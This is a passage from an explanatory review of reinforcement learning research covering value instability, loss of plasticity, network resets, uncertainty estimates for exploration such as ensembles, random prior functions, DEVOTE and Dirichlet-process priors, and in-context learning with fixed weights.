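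Less is certain about neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear function whose values diverge even with on-policy data, but they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could behave that way. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), most research then concentrated on linear functions until DQN's results led to experiments on when networks remain stable in practice.

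*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) compared many variants of DQN in experiments. Combining deep networks with reinforcement learning did not usually lead to instability, contrary to the common view. Using a separate network for the targets and limiting overestimation greatly reduced the instability that did occur, but neither eliminated it. Values became less stable when the agent strongly favoured certain experiences in the buffer, which makes the data more off-policy.

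### Loss of plasticity

A network whose values stay finite can still stop learning. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (*AltNet*, 2026) say that a network has lost plasticity when further training improves it less effectively than it would a freshly initialised one. Dohare and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) showed that networks trained on a long sequence of tasks get worse at learning new ones. Loss of plasticity is harder to avoid in reinforcement learning, even with a single task, because the agent's data changes as its policy improves and its targets change with its own estimates.

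One sign of the problem is dormant neurons. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a neuron's input below zero for all data, its output and gradient are both zero, so further training on that data can't revive it.

Another sign is falling rank, which means that the network's features become more alike and can vary in fewer independent ways. The corridor with one weight is an extreme case. Its gradient inner products form a 4 × 4 matrix of rank one, so training can change the four values only in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3 : 4.

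Growing weights also hinder learning, because a step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe this as a fall in the effective learning rate. If the weights double, the effective rate falls to a quarter with plain gradient descent and to a half with Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales gradients. These figures are exact for networks whose output stays the same when all weights grow by the same factor, and approximate for many others.

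Finally, networks can overfit to early data, which researchers call primacy bias. Lyle and colleagues showed this outside reinforcement learning by training image classifiers on 10% or 50% of a dataset before adding the rest. With ordinary training, these classifiers ended up less accurate than classifiers trained on all the images from the start. An agent's earliest experience is a bad basis for learning because it comes from a policy that is close to random.

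None of these signs explains every case. Maheshwari and colleagues cite work that found, for each proposed explanation, cases where its link to plasticity disappeared or reversed. They conclude that the precise cause is still unknown.

### Why new data has less and less effect

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, propose a theory with two mechanisms. The first is a loss of rank in the matrix of gradient inner products. Random initial weights give a sufficiently large network a full-rank matrix, but in reinforcement learning each round of training starts from the weights the previous round produced, which are not guaranteed to do so.

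The second mechanism is that new experience has less effect as the buffer grows. Suppose the buffer keeps everything and the network has just reached the lowest possible error on its contents. The gradient from the old data is then zero. When the k-th episode arrives, it makes up 1/k of the buffer, so its gradient has a weight of only 1/k. That is 10% for the tenth episode and 0.1% for the thousandth.

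Wu and colleagues' remedy is to sample recent experience more often. The sampling weight falls linearly with age until it reaches a minimum. If the line would reach zero at a million steps, an experience that is 250,000 steps old has three quarters of the weight of a new one. They report that this improved performance by between 13.7% and 30.1% across Atari games and simulated robots. When a simulated humanoid had to run, the gain was largest at five updates per step, the highest number they tested. When they favoured old experience instead, the agent learned less than with uniform sampling and its gradients became smaller.

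The experiments support the remedy better than the theory. The 1/k result leaves out changes in the targets, which Wu and colleagues can rule out only for the last step of an episode. It also assumes the buffer keeps growing. A fixed-size buffer discards old experience once full, so the share of new data stops falling. Favouring recent data might also help simply because that data comes from a better policy.

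### Resets and other ways to restore plasticity

The most direct remedy is to reset the network. The agent replaces its weights with new random ones, keeps its replay buffer and learns again from the stored experience. This removes dormant neurons, large weights and the effects of early training. But the agent performs badly until it has relearned, which could be dangerous in a robot or a medical system.

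AltNet avoids most of this drop by having one network act while another learns from the shared buffer. At fixed intervals, the agent resets the acting network and the other one takes over, so a newly reset network always trains before it acts. Maheshwari and colleagues tested this on four simulated robot tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy network together with a network for action values. On average, AltNet's performance over the whole of training was about 38% higher than that of plain SAC, 12% higher than that of ordinary resets and 6% higher than that of a method that resets the members of an ensemble one at a time.

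Resets also throw away useful features. Lyle and colleagues instead keep the weights from growing and periodically raise the learning rate. This closed the gap between image classifiers that started with part of the data and those that started with all of it. In Atari games, when the agent made one update every four steps, repeated increases usually performed about as well as a learning rate that fell once over the course of training. With more frequent updates, they improved scores in some games but made learning unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Stopping the increases after the first 40 million frames and continuing at a low rate greatly improved DQN and its extended version, Rainbow.

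Algorithms that don't use old data can also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that trains only on recent data from its own policy, in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the extent of the loss depends significantly on the policy's standard deviation, which controls how much the agent varies its actions and which designers usually choose with exploration in mind.

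How well a network keeps learning also depends on how abruptly its task changes. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) reports an experiment in which a network had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. After 50 tasks, its accuracy had fallen from 100% to the level of random guessing. When the labels instead changed from one set to the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Steps of 50% helped only a little. Liu and Mou conclude that standard tests with sudden changes may exaggerate the loss of learning ability. However, they tested only image and text tasks, and a reinforcement learning agent can face both gradual change as its policy improves and sudden change when it first reaches a new part of its environment.

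### Learning from noisy observations

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tried to separate loss of plasticity from unstable values. They trained SAC agents for a million steps on three simulated robot tasks and added random noise to the agents' observations or actions. They compared plain SAC against versions with resets every 200,000 steps, with layer normalisation (which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale), and with both.

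To measure plasticity, they added random offsets to the current network's outputs and briefly trained the network to match these targets. Plasticity is the fraction of the initial error that this training removes, so if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. Because the targets are always close to the network's current outputs, the test is about equally hard at every stage of training.

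The effect of noise on plasticity depended on the task. In the task where a four-legged robot runs, more noise in the observations led to lower plasticity, and most of the agents that did no better than random had lost almost all their plasticity. In the easiest task, with a two-legged walker, noise kept the networks more plastic, perhaps because it stopped them from settling early on a simple behaviour, but the more plastic agents did slightly worse.

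Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage across all three tasks combined grew as observations became noisier. Adding layer normalisation to resets made results worse at every noise level. Layer normalisation alone mostly kept values from diverging but did not fully prevent loss of plasticity.

Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that unstable values, rather than a gradual loss of plasticity, were the main cause of failure in the hardest settings. Their evidence comes mainly from one task, a running four-legged robot. With the strongest observation noise, plain SAC's values grew dramatically on this task, and the agent never recovered. For a walking humanoid with the same noise, values did not grow this way, and all four versions ended up about equally bad. With five runs per setting, the experiment shows that noise can trigger divergence, but not that divergence is the usual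 reason for failure under noise.

Value divergence and plasticity loss are hard to separate because the first can cause the second. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite earlier findings that plasticity loss is especially severe when networks have to fit very large target values. An early period of diverging values could therefore leave a network less able to learn even after the values have come back down.

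### Do larger networks or classification losses solve the problem?

A larger network could in principle have enough weights to change one value without disturbing others. Hanna's slides list larger networks as a way to reduce excessive generalisation. The 2018 experiments with DQN began with a similar expectation, but the effect of network size turned out to be more complicated.

Some theoretical results for very wide networks are encouraging. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a proof that deep Q-learning finds the optimal policy if the network is wide enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In their own analysis of infinitely wide networks, the gradient inner products stay constant during training, even when the batches change. They also derive an exact formula for how the values change while the targets are fixed, as they are in DQN between copies to the target network. The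 matrix of inner products keeps its full rank, so one of Wu and colleagues' two causes of plasticity loss doesn't arise.

But constant inner products also mean that the network doesn't learn new features, and learning features is a large part of what makes real networks useful. St-Arnaud and colleagues tested their formula only in a deterministic grid environment, where learning was stable. Their test doesn't show that a large but finite network will learn reliably from images or noisy sensors.

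The experiments suggest that making networks larger isn't enough on its own. Wu and colleagues changed how the agent samples its data, and some of their gains came from agents built on SimBa, an architecture designed to let reinforcement learning networks grow larger. If SimBa had solved the problem, that change should have made little difference. Maheshwari and colleagues tested whether AltNet's advantage came from having two networks' worth of weights by shrinking both networks until their total size matched a single SAC network. Performance stayed almost the same.

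Another proposal changes what the network predicts. Value networks normally output a single number and are trained to minimise its squared difference from the target. With a classification loss, the network instead outputs a probability for each of several fixed values. If these are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, one way to encode a target of 0.73 is to give 0.7 a probability of 70% and 0.8 a probability of 30%. The agent's estimate is the average of the fixed values, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

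This limits the damage a single bad target can do. With a squared error, a target 100 times as far from the estimate produces a gradient 100 times as large, while the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to each output score never exceeds 1. The estimate also can't leave the range of the fixed values, but it can still be wrong within that range because the targets still depend on the network's own estimates.

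Farebrother and colleagues compared classification and squared-error losses on Atari games in 2024. According to Bordne and Biedenkapp, classification did better only when the agent's actions were noisy, and Farebrother and colleagues attributed this to less overfitting to noisy targets. A classification loss therefore seems to help with noise in particular, and this comparison gives no reason to expect it to fix values that are unstable for other reasons.

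## Can a neural network represent what it does not know?

Like a table of action values, a deep Q-network (DQN) gives only point estimates. To represent its uncertainty, the agent needs a range of plausible value functions that agree where it has data and differ where it has none.

### Why exact posteriors are out of reach

The posterior over shared weights is exactly Gaussian only if the estimate is linear in those weights. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so its posterior has no such formula. The posterior also has many separate peaks, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the weights but not the output. A layer of 20 neurons can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

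Some sampling methods approach the exact posterior if they run long enough, but Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that these methods require too much computation for large networks. Choosing a prior is also difficult. Vashishtha (2026) argues in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* that designers often know something about an environment's rewards or movements but can rarely translate it into a prior over individual weights.

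*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) showed that two popular shortcuts fail even in simple cases. One is dropout, which switches off random neurons. Some researchers treat the resulting variation in output as a posterior. But at a fixed dropout rate, this variation is the same whether each data point appears once or 1,000 times, so it can't reflect the amount of evidence.

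The other shortcut, variational inference, fits a simple distribution to the posterior. Many agents do this by minimising the expected squared difference between an estimate X and an independent target Y. Suppose Y has mean 2 and variance 1. The expected squared difference is then (mean of X − 2)² + (variance of X) + 1, which is smallest when X has mean 2 and no variance. The agent therefore becomes certain about a state's value even though that value depends on a later state whose value is still uncertain.

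### Ensembles and random prior functions

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a more practical substitute, an ensemble version of DQN. It trains each of its K networks on a different random selection of the agent's experience and follows one randomly drawn network for a whole episode. This is posterior sampling with the K networks used in place of the true posterior. Choosing an action takes no more computation than in DQN, but the agent has to store and train all K networks, so practical ensembles often have ten members or fewer. The paper reports faster learning and higher total scores in most Atari games.

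The ensemble has a weakness when rewards are rare. Until the agent finds its first reward, every network trains only on rewards of zero. All of them may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited, which leaves the agent with no incentive to visit those states.

In 2018, Osband and colleagues proposed adding a fixed random network pₖ, the prior function, to each trainable network fₖ:

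Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a)

The agent adjusts only fₖ, so that the sum of fₖ and the prior function matches the training targets. Suppose a prior function outputs 0.3 in a visited state with a target of 0, and 0.6 in an unvisited state. The trainable network learns to output −0.3 in the visited state. If this learning generalizes so that the network outputs −0.2 in the unvisited state, the sum there is 0.4, and this ensemble member gives the agent a reason to visit that state. Each prior function is an additional network that the agent must store and evaluate but does not train.

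For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method produces exact samples from the posterior, but this is not guaranteed for deep networks. Suppose a single weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent observes the value 1 with a noise variance of 1. The posterior then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. The method draws one number around the observation and one from the prior, both with variance 1, and picks the weight closest to both. That weight is the average of the two draws, so it has the same mean and variance as the posterior.

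### Deep exploration in a chain

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the term deep exploration for choosing actions by considering what they will let the agent learn later, possibly many steps away. Random exploration doesn't do this, and neither do myopic methods, which consider only what the next observation will reveal. With either approach, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states.

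The standard test is DeepSea, a chain that resembles the combination lock because its reward lies at the end of N correct steps. In the 2018 version, the agent starts at the top left of a grid, falls one row per step and moves left or right. The action that moves it right varies from cell to cell. Moving right at every step earns a reward of 1, but each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so a perfect episode returns 0.99. No other path returns more than 0. A random agent succeeds with probability 1/2ᴺ, which is about one in a million for N = 20 and one in 10¹⁵ for N = 50. The agent also learns to go left to avoid the small penalties, which makes the reward even harder to find.

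An agent that commits to one sampled value function can reach distant states that random actions rarely reach. Suppose it already knows how to make ten moves to the right, and one ensemble member gives a high value to the next, unvisited cell. Bootstrapping carries that value back to the start. When the agent draws this member, it makes all ten moves in a row and reaches the new cell. If it chose at random at each step, it would get there on average once in 1,024 episodes. The agent can keep extending its path as long as some member gives a high value to the next new cell each time. No prior function has to favour the entire path, which would be exponentially unlikely.

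Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 small networks on chains of up to 60 steps. With prior functions, the learning time grew roughly as N³, where N is the number of steps. Going from 20 to 60 steps multiplies N³ by 27, compared with about 10¹² for 2ᴺ. Ensembles without prior functions, and ensembles whose weights were pulled towards random initial values, did much better than epsilon-greedy exploration but failed to scale to the longest chains.

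A second test required an agent to swing a pole upright from a hanging position, with a penalty for moving the cart and a reward only once the pole was upright, balanced and centred. Only the ensemble with prior functions learned the task, and no other method ever earned a positive total reward. Prior functions also greatly improved results in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where even a good player can go hundreds of steps without a reward, though this finding is based on three runs per setting.

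### Uncertainty in the last layer only

A design that needs less computation keeps one network and treats only its last layer as uncertain. Each action's value is a weighted sum of the features φ(s) that the earlier layers compute. If the features are fixed, the last layer's weights have an exact Gaussian posterior. The Bayesian deep Q-network (BDQN), proposed in 2018, draws last-layer weights from this posterior and takes the action with the highest resulting value. With 512 features and four actions, the covariance matrices add about a million numbers.

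Vashishtha objects that this design ignores uncertainty about the features. The variance of an action's value is φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s), where Σ is the covariance matrix of that action's weights. If Σ is the identity matrix, the variance is 2 for a state with features (1, 1) and 0.01 for a state with features (0.1, 0). For a state it has never seen, the network may compute features near zero or features that closely resemble those of familiar states, and in both cases the agent is confident about the unfamiliar state.

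The features also keep changing during training, so evidence collected with old features doesn't fit the new ones. An agent could correct this by recomputing the posterior from its replay buffer, but that wouldn't restore uncertainty that the features have already lost.

In Vashishtha's test on a 20-step chain, neither BDQN nor plain DQN found the reward in any of ten runs of 10,000 episodes. This shows that representing uncertainty only in the last layer can be insufficient for exploration, but not which of the proposed causes was responsible.

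### A random index as an extra input

An epistemic neural network takes a random number or vector z, the epistemic index, as an extra input. Each value of z selects one complete function, and the output varies with z where more data could change the prediction. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) explains that an ensemble is a special case in which z identifies the chosen member. An agent can draw z at the start of an episode and keep it until the end, as it would keep one member of an ensemble.

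The index z lets a network make joint predictions about several outcomes. In an example from Osband and colleagues' 2021 paper, a network gives a drawing a 50% chance of being labelled a rabbit and a 50% chance of being labelled a duck. If people are evenly split about the drawing, the probability that two people both choose "rabbit" is 0.25. If everyone would choose the same label but the network has too little data to predict which, the probability is 0.5. An ordinary network multiplies its separate predictions and gets 0.25 in both cases. An epistemic network can represent the second case by giving "rabbit" a probability of 1 for half the values of z and 0 for the other half, which makes the joint probability 0.5.

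Osband and colleagues proved that accurate predictions of single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, while sufficiently accurate joint predictions lead to near-optimal decisions. They also introduced the epinet, a small network that takes z and the features of a larger network as inputs and contains a fixed random prior. The agent adds the epinet's output to the larger network's output. To try many values of z, the agent runs the larger network once and reruns only the epinet.

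On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it had fewer weights than two of those networks combined. The main experiments tested classification rather than exploration.

### Why the spread of returns is a different quantity

Distributional reinforcement learning also replaces a single value with a distribution, but over returns. Suppose an agent repeatedly tosses a fair coin and receives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The learned distribution comes to put about half its weight on 0 and half on 1, and its standard deviation stays near 0.5 however long the agent plays. A posterior over the coin's average reward narrows as the agent plays, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000.

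The spread of returns that persists as an agent learns is aleatoric uncertainty, so it is a poor guide to exploration. D4PG, a strong distributional agent, was one of the methods that never earned a positive total reward in the pole experiment.

Predicting a distribution of returns can still make training more stable. DEVOTE, an algorithm from September 2026, predicts one for its ordinary value estimates and measures its epistemic uncertainty separately.

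### DEVOTE: three failures and their remedies

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) examines why networks with random priors explore well in some environments and badly in others. It identifies three separate failures and introduces DEVOTE to correct them.

**An ensemble can be too certain between data points.** The usual prior function is a randomly initialised network, which is almost a straight line over a small range of inputs. Two clusters of data are enough to determine a straight line, so the ensemble's members also make similar predictions in the gap between them, where those predictions may be wrong. DEVOTE instead builds its priors from random cosine waves. Their length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function varies, and the correlation between its values at two inputs a distance d apart is about exp(−d²/2ℓ²). With ℓ = 1,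 the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1 but only 0.01 at a distance of 3, so data at one point hardly constrains the function 3 units away.

**The random prior leaks into the reward signal.** With a fixed prior g added to the trainable network, Q-learning is equivalent to training that network on the altered reward

r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

Suppose a step earns nothing, γ is 0.9, and the prior outputs −0.5 before the step and 0.8 after it. The trainable network then learns from a reward of 0.72 + 0.5 = 1.22. With exact learning this would be harmless, because each prior term added at one step disappears at the next. In a network that makes errors, the extra terms act as noise, and bootstrapping spreads it. DEVOTE divides the work among three trainable networks:

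- The base network learns the expected return from the real rewards alone.
- The corrector learns to output −g for the states and actions in the replay buffer. The remainder, the corrector's output plus g, shrinks towards zero there and can stay large elsewhere.
- The residual bootstrap network predicts the discounted sum of the remainders that lie ahead.

The last network uses the absolute value of each remainder, so positive and negative ones can't cancel each other out. With DEVOTE's discount factor of 0.998, a remainder 100 steps away still counts for 82% of its size. This gives the agent a reason to make long trips to unfamiliar states.

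When an agent explores by seeking novelty, each discovery removes the novelty that led to it. The exploration target therefore keeps changing, and the networks trained to track it lose plasticity, the ability to adapt. DEVOTE counters this with periodic partial resets, which mix the weights of the residual bootstrap network and the exploration policy with new random ones, in equal parts by default. It doesn't reset the base network, so it keeps what that network has learned about rewards. In a U-shaped maze with no rewards, an agent without resets got stuck in the part it had already explored, while one with resets continued into the other arm.

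DEVOTE stores these networks and two policies, one for collecting reward and one for exploring. The exploration policy chooses all actions during training. It maximises the base network's estimate plus a bonus for present and future remainders, averaged over several random priors, rather than committing to one sampled value function.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four other agents, using five runs per environment. The baselines were:

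- Plain soft actor-critic (SAC).
- An ensemble with ordinary random priors.
- Random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching states where a trained network fails to imitate a fixed random one.
- SOMBRL, which measures uncertainty in a learned model of the environment.

| Environment | Training steps | Result for DEVOTE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 50 × 50 grid, no reward | 500,000 | Matched the best baseline in states covered |
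| Spiral maze, no reward | 5 million | Covered the most states |
| Two-legged running robot, no reward | 5 million | Covered the most states |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 40 million | Highest return |
| Robot arm that lifts and places a cube | 40 million | Highest return |

The baselines were much less consistent. The ensemble did well in the spiral maze but gained little over SAC in the other two reward-free tests. RND failed in the spiral maze but was the only baseline to solve the four-legged robot's task.

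When Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed one component at a time, resets mattered most in the spiral maze, while the new priors and the separate training of uncertainty mattered more for the running robot. They chose the length scale for each environment after comparing exploration performance in preliminary tests, which may have given DEVOTE an advantage. The best length scale was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 for the running robot. In all the tests, the agent received direct measurements of the state rather than camera images.

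### A prior over the data instead of the weights

A learner with unlimited data would have no epistemic uncertainty, so Vashishtha's method, from October 2026, places a prior on the unknown distribution that generates the data. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over data distributions. In practice, a draw from the posterior is a mixture of real and invented data points with random weights. A network trained on this mixture is one sample, and networks trained on different mixtures differ most where there are only invented points.

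The reinforcement learning version, DP-DQN, stores a single value network, its target network and a replay buffer. Before each episode on the chain, it does the following:

1. It invents 50 transitions with random states, actions and next states, and with rewards between 0 and 1.
2. It trains the network on these together with batches of real experience, for half as many updates as the episode has steps.
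3. It freezes the weights and follows the highest values until the episode ends.

After n real observations, the invented data have an expected share of the total weight of

(α + 1) / (α + 1 + n)

where α is the strength of the prior. With α = 3, the share is 50% after four observations, 3.8% after 100 and 0.004% after 100,000. A buffer full of unrewarded steps would therefore end exploration too early. To prevent this, Vashishtha replaces n with a count that rises quickly only when prediction errors are large. This keeps the agent exploring, but its samples no longer come from the posterior that the theory describes.

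On the 20-step chain, DP-DQN solved all ten runs, taking 602 episodes on average, while an ensemble of 20 networks with prior functions needed 5,210. DP-DQN used 5 seconds of processor time in total, compared with 103 for the ensemble. It also solved a 50-step chain in 1,925 episodes on average, and its learning time grew roughly as N^1.45. Without invented data, DP-DQN never found the reward.

These results depend heavily on the designer's choice of invented rewards. The invented rewards average 0.5, far more than the penalty for moving right, so they push the agent towards anything new. When Vashishtha drew them from a distribution centred on zero, the agent failed on the 20-step chain. In another test, a corridor with a small tempting reward at the start, the agent found the goal in its first episode, but the invented rewards already favoured the correct action, averaging 1 for it and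 0 for the wrong one. In RiverSwim, where the agent has to swim against a current, DP-DQN needed 27 episodes and ordinary posterior sampling 7.

A single network's weights hold only one plausible value function at a time, so nobody can read the agent's uncertainty from them. To measure that uncertainty, Vashishtha had to train ten networks on different mixtures.

### How reliable are the estimates away from the data?

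Vashishtha measured this on data points arranged in a ring with nothing in the middle. Converted to standard deviations, the spread of the networks' predictions in the hole was about 1.2 with the Dirichlet process method, 0.4 with random prior functions and 0.3 with a plain ensemble. On the ring, the spread was much smaller for all three methods. But the invented data had a standard deviation of 1.5, while the formula behind the real data only gives values between −1 and 1. The wide spread in the hole therefore mostly reflects the chosen prior and doesn't show that the Dirichlet process method estimates its own errors more accurately.

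Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared uncertainty with error on eight standard datasets. They sorted the data points by one input and held out the middle third, which left a gap in the training data. The first column of the table gives the probability that a badly predicted point from the gap has a higher uncertainty than a familiar point, where 0.5 is chance. The second column gives the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error.

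| Method | Detecting unfamiliar points | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors were best at detecting unfamiliar points, but the plain ensemble's uncertainty was a better guide to the size of the errors. One likely reason is that the networks with priors computed their uncertainty from the inputs alone, so it could reflect distance from the data but not how hard the function was to predict. Even the ensemble's uncertainty correlated only weakly with error size (0.304).

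Value estimates have the same limits. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy for swinging up a pole, DEVOTE's separate training made the estimated uncertainty low in frequently visited states and high in rare ones, while ordinary Q-learning targets made it nearly uniform. In parts of the rarely visited region, both methods still predicted the value badly, and the true value could lie more than one standard deviation from the prediction. Current uncertainty estimates can therefore often direct exploration towards unfamiliar states, but they don't reliably indicate how wrong the predictions there will be.

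## Can an agent learn while its weights stay fixed?

An agent can store what it learns outside its network's weights, and so improve with experience while the weights stay the same. A recurrent network carries a vector of activations from one step to the next, a language model can use its earlier attempts when they are in its context (the text it receives as input), and a program around the model can keep records in an external memory.

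### Training a network to learn in its activations

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks instead of one. Suppose each task is a pair of slot machines with new, unknown payout probabilities, and the agent gets 20 plays before the next pair arrives. The weights can't store which machine is better, because the answer changes with every task, but they can store a good method for finding out. A recurrent network can represent such a method with two functions:

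sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁; θ)

yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁; θ)

The input xₜ contains the latest action and reward, sₜ is the vector of activations, and the output yₜ gives the probability of each action. Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average return over all tasks. After training, θ stays fixed and only s changes as the agent plays. Each new task starts from the same initial s.

The network has to learn what to keep in s, and this learning can fail at the start. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (Aberdeen and Baxter, early 2000s) analyses a simple version of the problem. The agent has a finite set of internal states, and policy-gradient training adjusts both how it moves between them and how it acts in each. If the agent initially acts the same way in every internal state, switching between them has no effect on reward, so the gradient for the memory parameters is exactly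 zero. Aberdeen and Baxter's remedy was to let each internal state lead to only a few others, so that different histories usually end in different internal states.

A Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is the distribution of training tasks also maximises the average return over those tasks. A perfectly trained network with enough memory should therefore act Bayes-optimally. With two slot machines, it would have to track the equivalent of four counts, the wins and losses on each machine.

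### Do the activations match the exact posterior?

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-machine bandit tasks, all simple enough to solve exactly. In one prediction task, the network had to predict the tosses of a coin whose probability of heads was drawn from a Beta(1, 1) distribution. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

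The researchers compared the internal states by giving both agents the same inputs and training a small network to translate the recurrent network's activations into the exact posterior statistics, such as the counts of heads and tails. When the Bayes-optimal agent acted on the translated statistics, its outputs closely matched the recurrent network's, so the translation had kept the information that mattered for behaviour.

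Translation in the opposite direction, from the Bayes-optimal agent's states to the recurrent network's, was less reliable. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the Bayes-optimal agent ends in the same state after both. The network may end in a different state after each, so the counts alone can't determine which state it is in. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need, since training doesn't reward them for storing less.

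Comparing outputs matters because translating states alone proves little. In the bandit tasks, the researchers could often translate the activations of untrained networks about as well as those of trained ones. A large random network tends to give every history its own pattern of activations, so the counts can be recovered even though the network doesn't use them.

### Transformers that learn from their context

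A transformer can also learn with fixed weights, using a record of its experience in its context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning for learning that takes place while a network computes its output, without updates to its weights. The main sign of this learning is that performance improves as the context fills with information about the task.

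One such system, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), is trained on records of past plays labelled with the best action for each task. Earlier theory showed that it performs posterior sampling if the model is expressive enough and the training data is unlimited. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models do this by checking for two properties that any posterior sampler must have in the bandit tasks they used.

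The first property is that only the relevant statistics matter. If a machine has paid 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, reordering the payments or replacing them with three others that have the same total should make no difference. The second property is that data a posterior sampler generates from its own predictions should leave its action probabilities unchanged on average. Similarly, if an agent with a Beta(1, 1) distribution for a coin imagines one more toss, its estimated probability of heads moves from 0.5 to either 0.667 or 0.333 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5.

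DPT failed every test of the first property. It can't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues tested the second property on two variants that can. One failed every time, and the other failed in all but two settings. Making the models ignore order didn't solve the problem, because their outputs still changed when individual rewards changed but the totals stayed the same. Yet one variant's regret on machines with Gaussian rewards closely followed that of Thompson sampling, so good decisions are not evidence of an exact posterior.

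The tests show that the deviations are systematic, but they may be small, because with 5,000 samples even a small consistent difference is statistically significant. The findings agree with earlier results on recurrent networks, which also acted almost optimally while treating equivalent histories differently.

### Tasks outside the training range

Even a perfectly trained network has the distribution of its training tasks as its prior. In another of the 2020 prediction tasks, the coins came from a Beta(1, 5) distribution, under which only one coin in 100,000 lands heads more than 90% of the time. If such a coin lands heads in 18 of 20 tosses, exact updating from this prior puts its probability of heads at 19/26, or 0.73, while an agent trained on Beta(1, 1) would estimate 19/22, or 0.86. A real network could do worse than either because it has hardly ever trained on such sequences.

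Some adaptation carries over to conditions that differ from training. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on 20 steps and found that they also worked for 30. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Is Enough* that Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on bandits and tested it on bandits where the opposite machines were best. It still improved with experience, so it can't simply have memorised which machines tend to pay.

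How well a model with fixed weights adapts to a new task depends on what is new about the task. The model in *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) uses examples in its context to predict what will happen next in a small grid world. It was trained on individual mechanisms and tested on unseen pairs of them. It predicted 31.6% of outcomes correctly without examples and 69.3% with 256 examples. In a task with continuous movement and unfamiliar force settings, accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 32.9%.

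The model had more difficulty with an unfamiliar rule. When the grid contained a new type of gate, examples improved overall accuracy but reduced it in cases where the gate should have blocked movement. In those cases, the model often predicted that the agent would pass straight through. An average score can therefore improve even when the model fails to learn the new rule. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers had overlooked whether adaptation outside the training range is safe.

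### Rewards in a language model's prompt

Song and colleagues tested whether an ordinary language model can learn from rewards in its context. After each attempt at a task, their program adds the answer and its numerical reward to the next prompt. The program also alternates between instructing the model to try something different from all earlier answers and instructing it to give the best answer based on the highest-scoring attempts.

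In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. It supplied its own rewards by rating from 0 to 3 how likely each step was to lead to a solution. Over 50 attempts, it found a correct answer to 90% of the problems. Taking independent samples and picking out any correct one solved 49%, and Reflexion, which has the model write comments on its mistakes, solved 44%.

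The rewards contributed to this improvement. Results got worse when every reward in the prompt was zero, and a version that only asked for new answers, without showing rewards, did significantly worse than the full method. Results also got worse when the prompt contained only the last three attempts.

The advantage was less clear in mathematics competitions. With Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, the method solved 80% of the problems from one competition, while Self-Refine, which has the model criticise and revise its answers, solved 83.3%. Without the reasoning mode, increasing the context length from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000 raised the same model's score on these problems from 40% to 46.7%.

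### MemRL: a value for every memory

An external memory can hold far more than a prompt, but the agent has to choose what to retrieve. Many systems retrieve the records most similar to the current task, although a similar record may describe an approach that doesn't work. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a value for each record from rewards, while the language model stays fixed.

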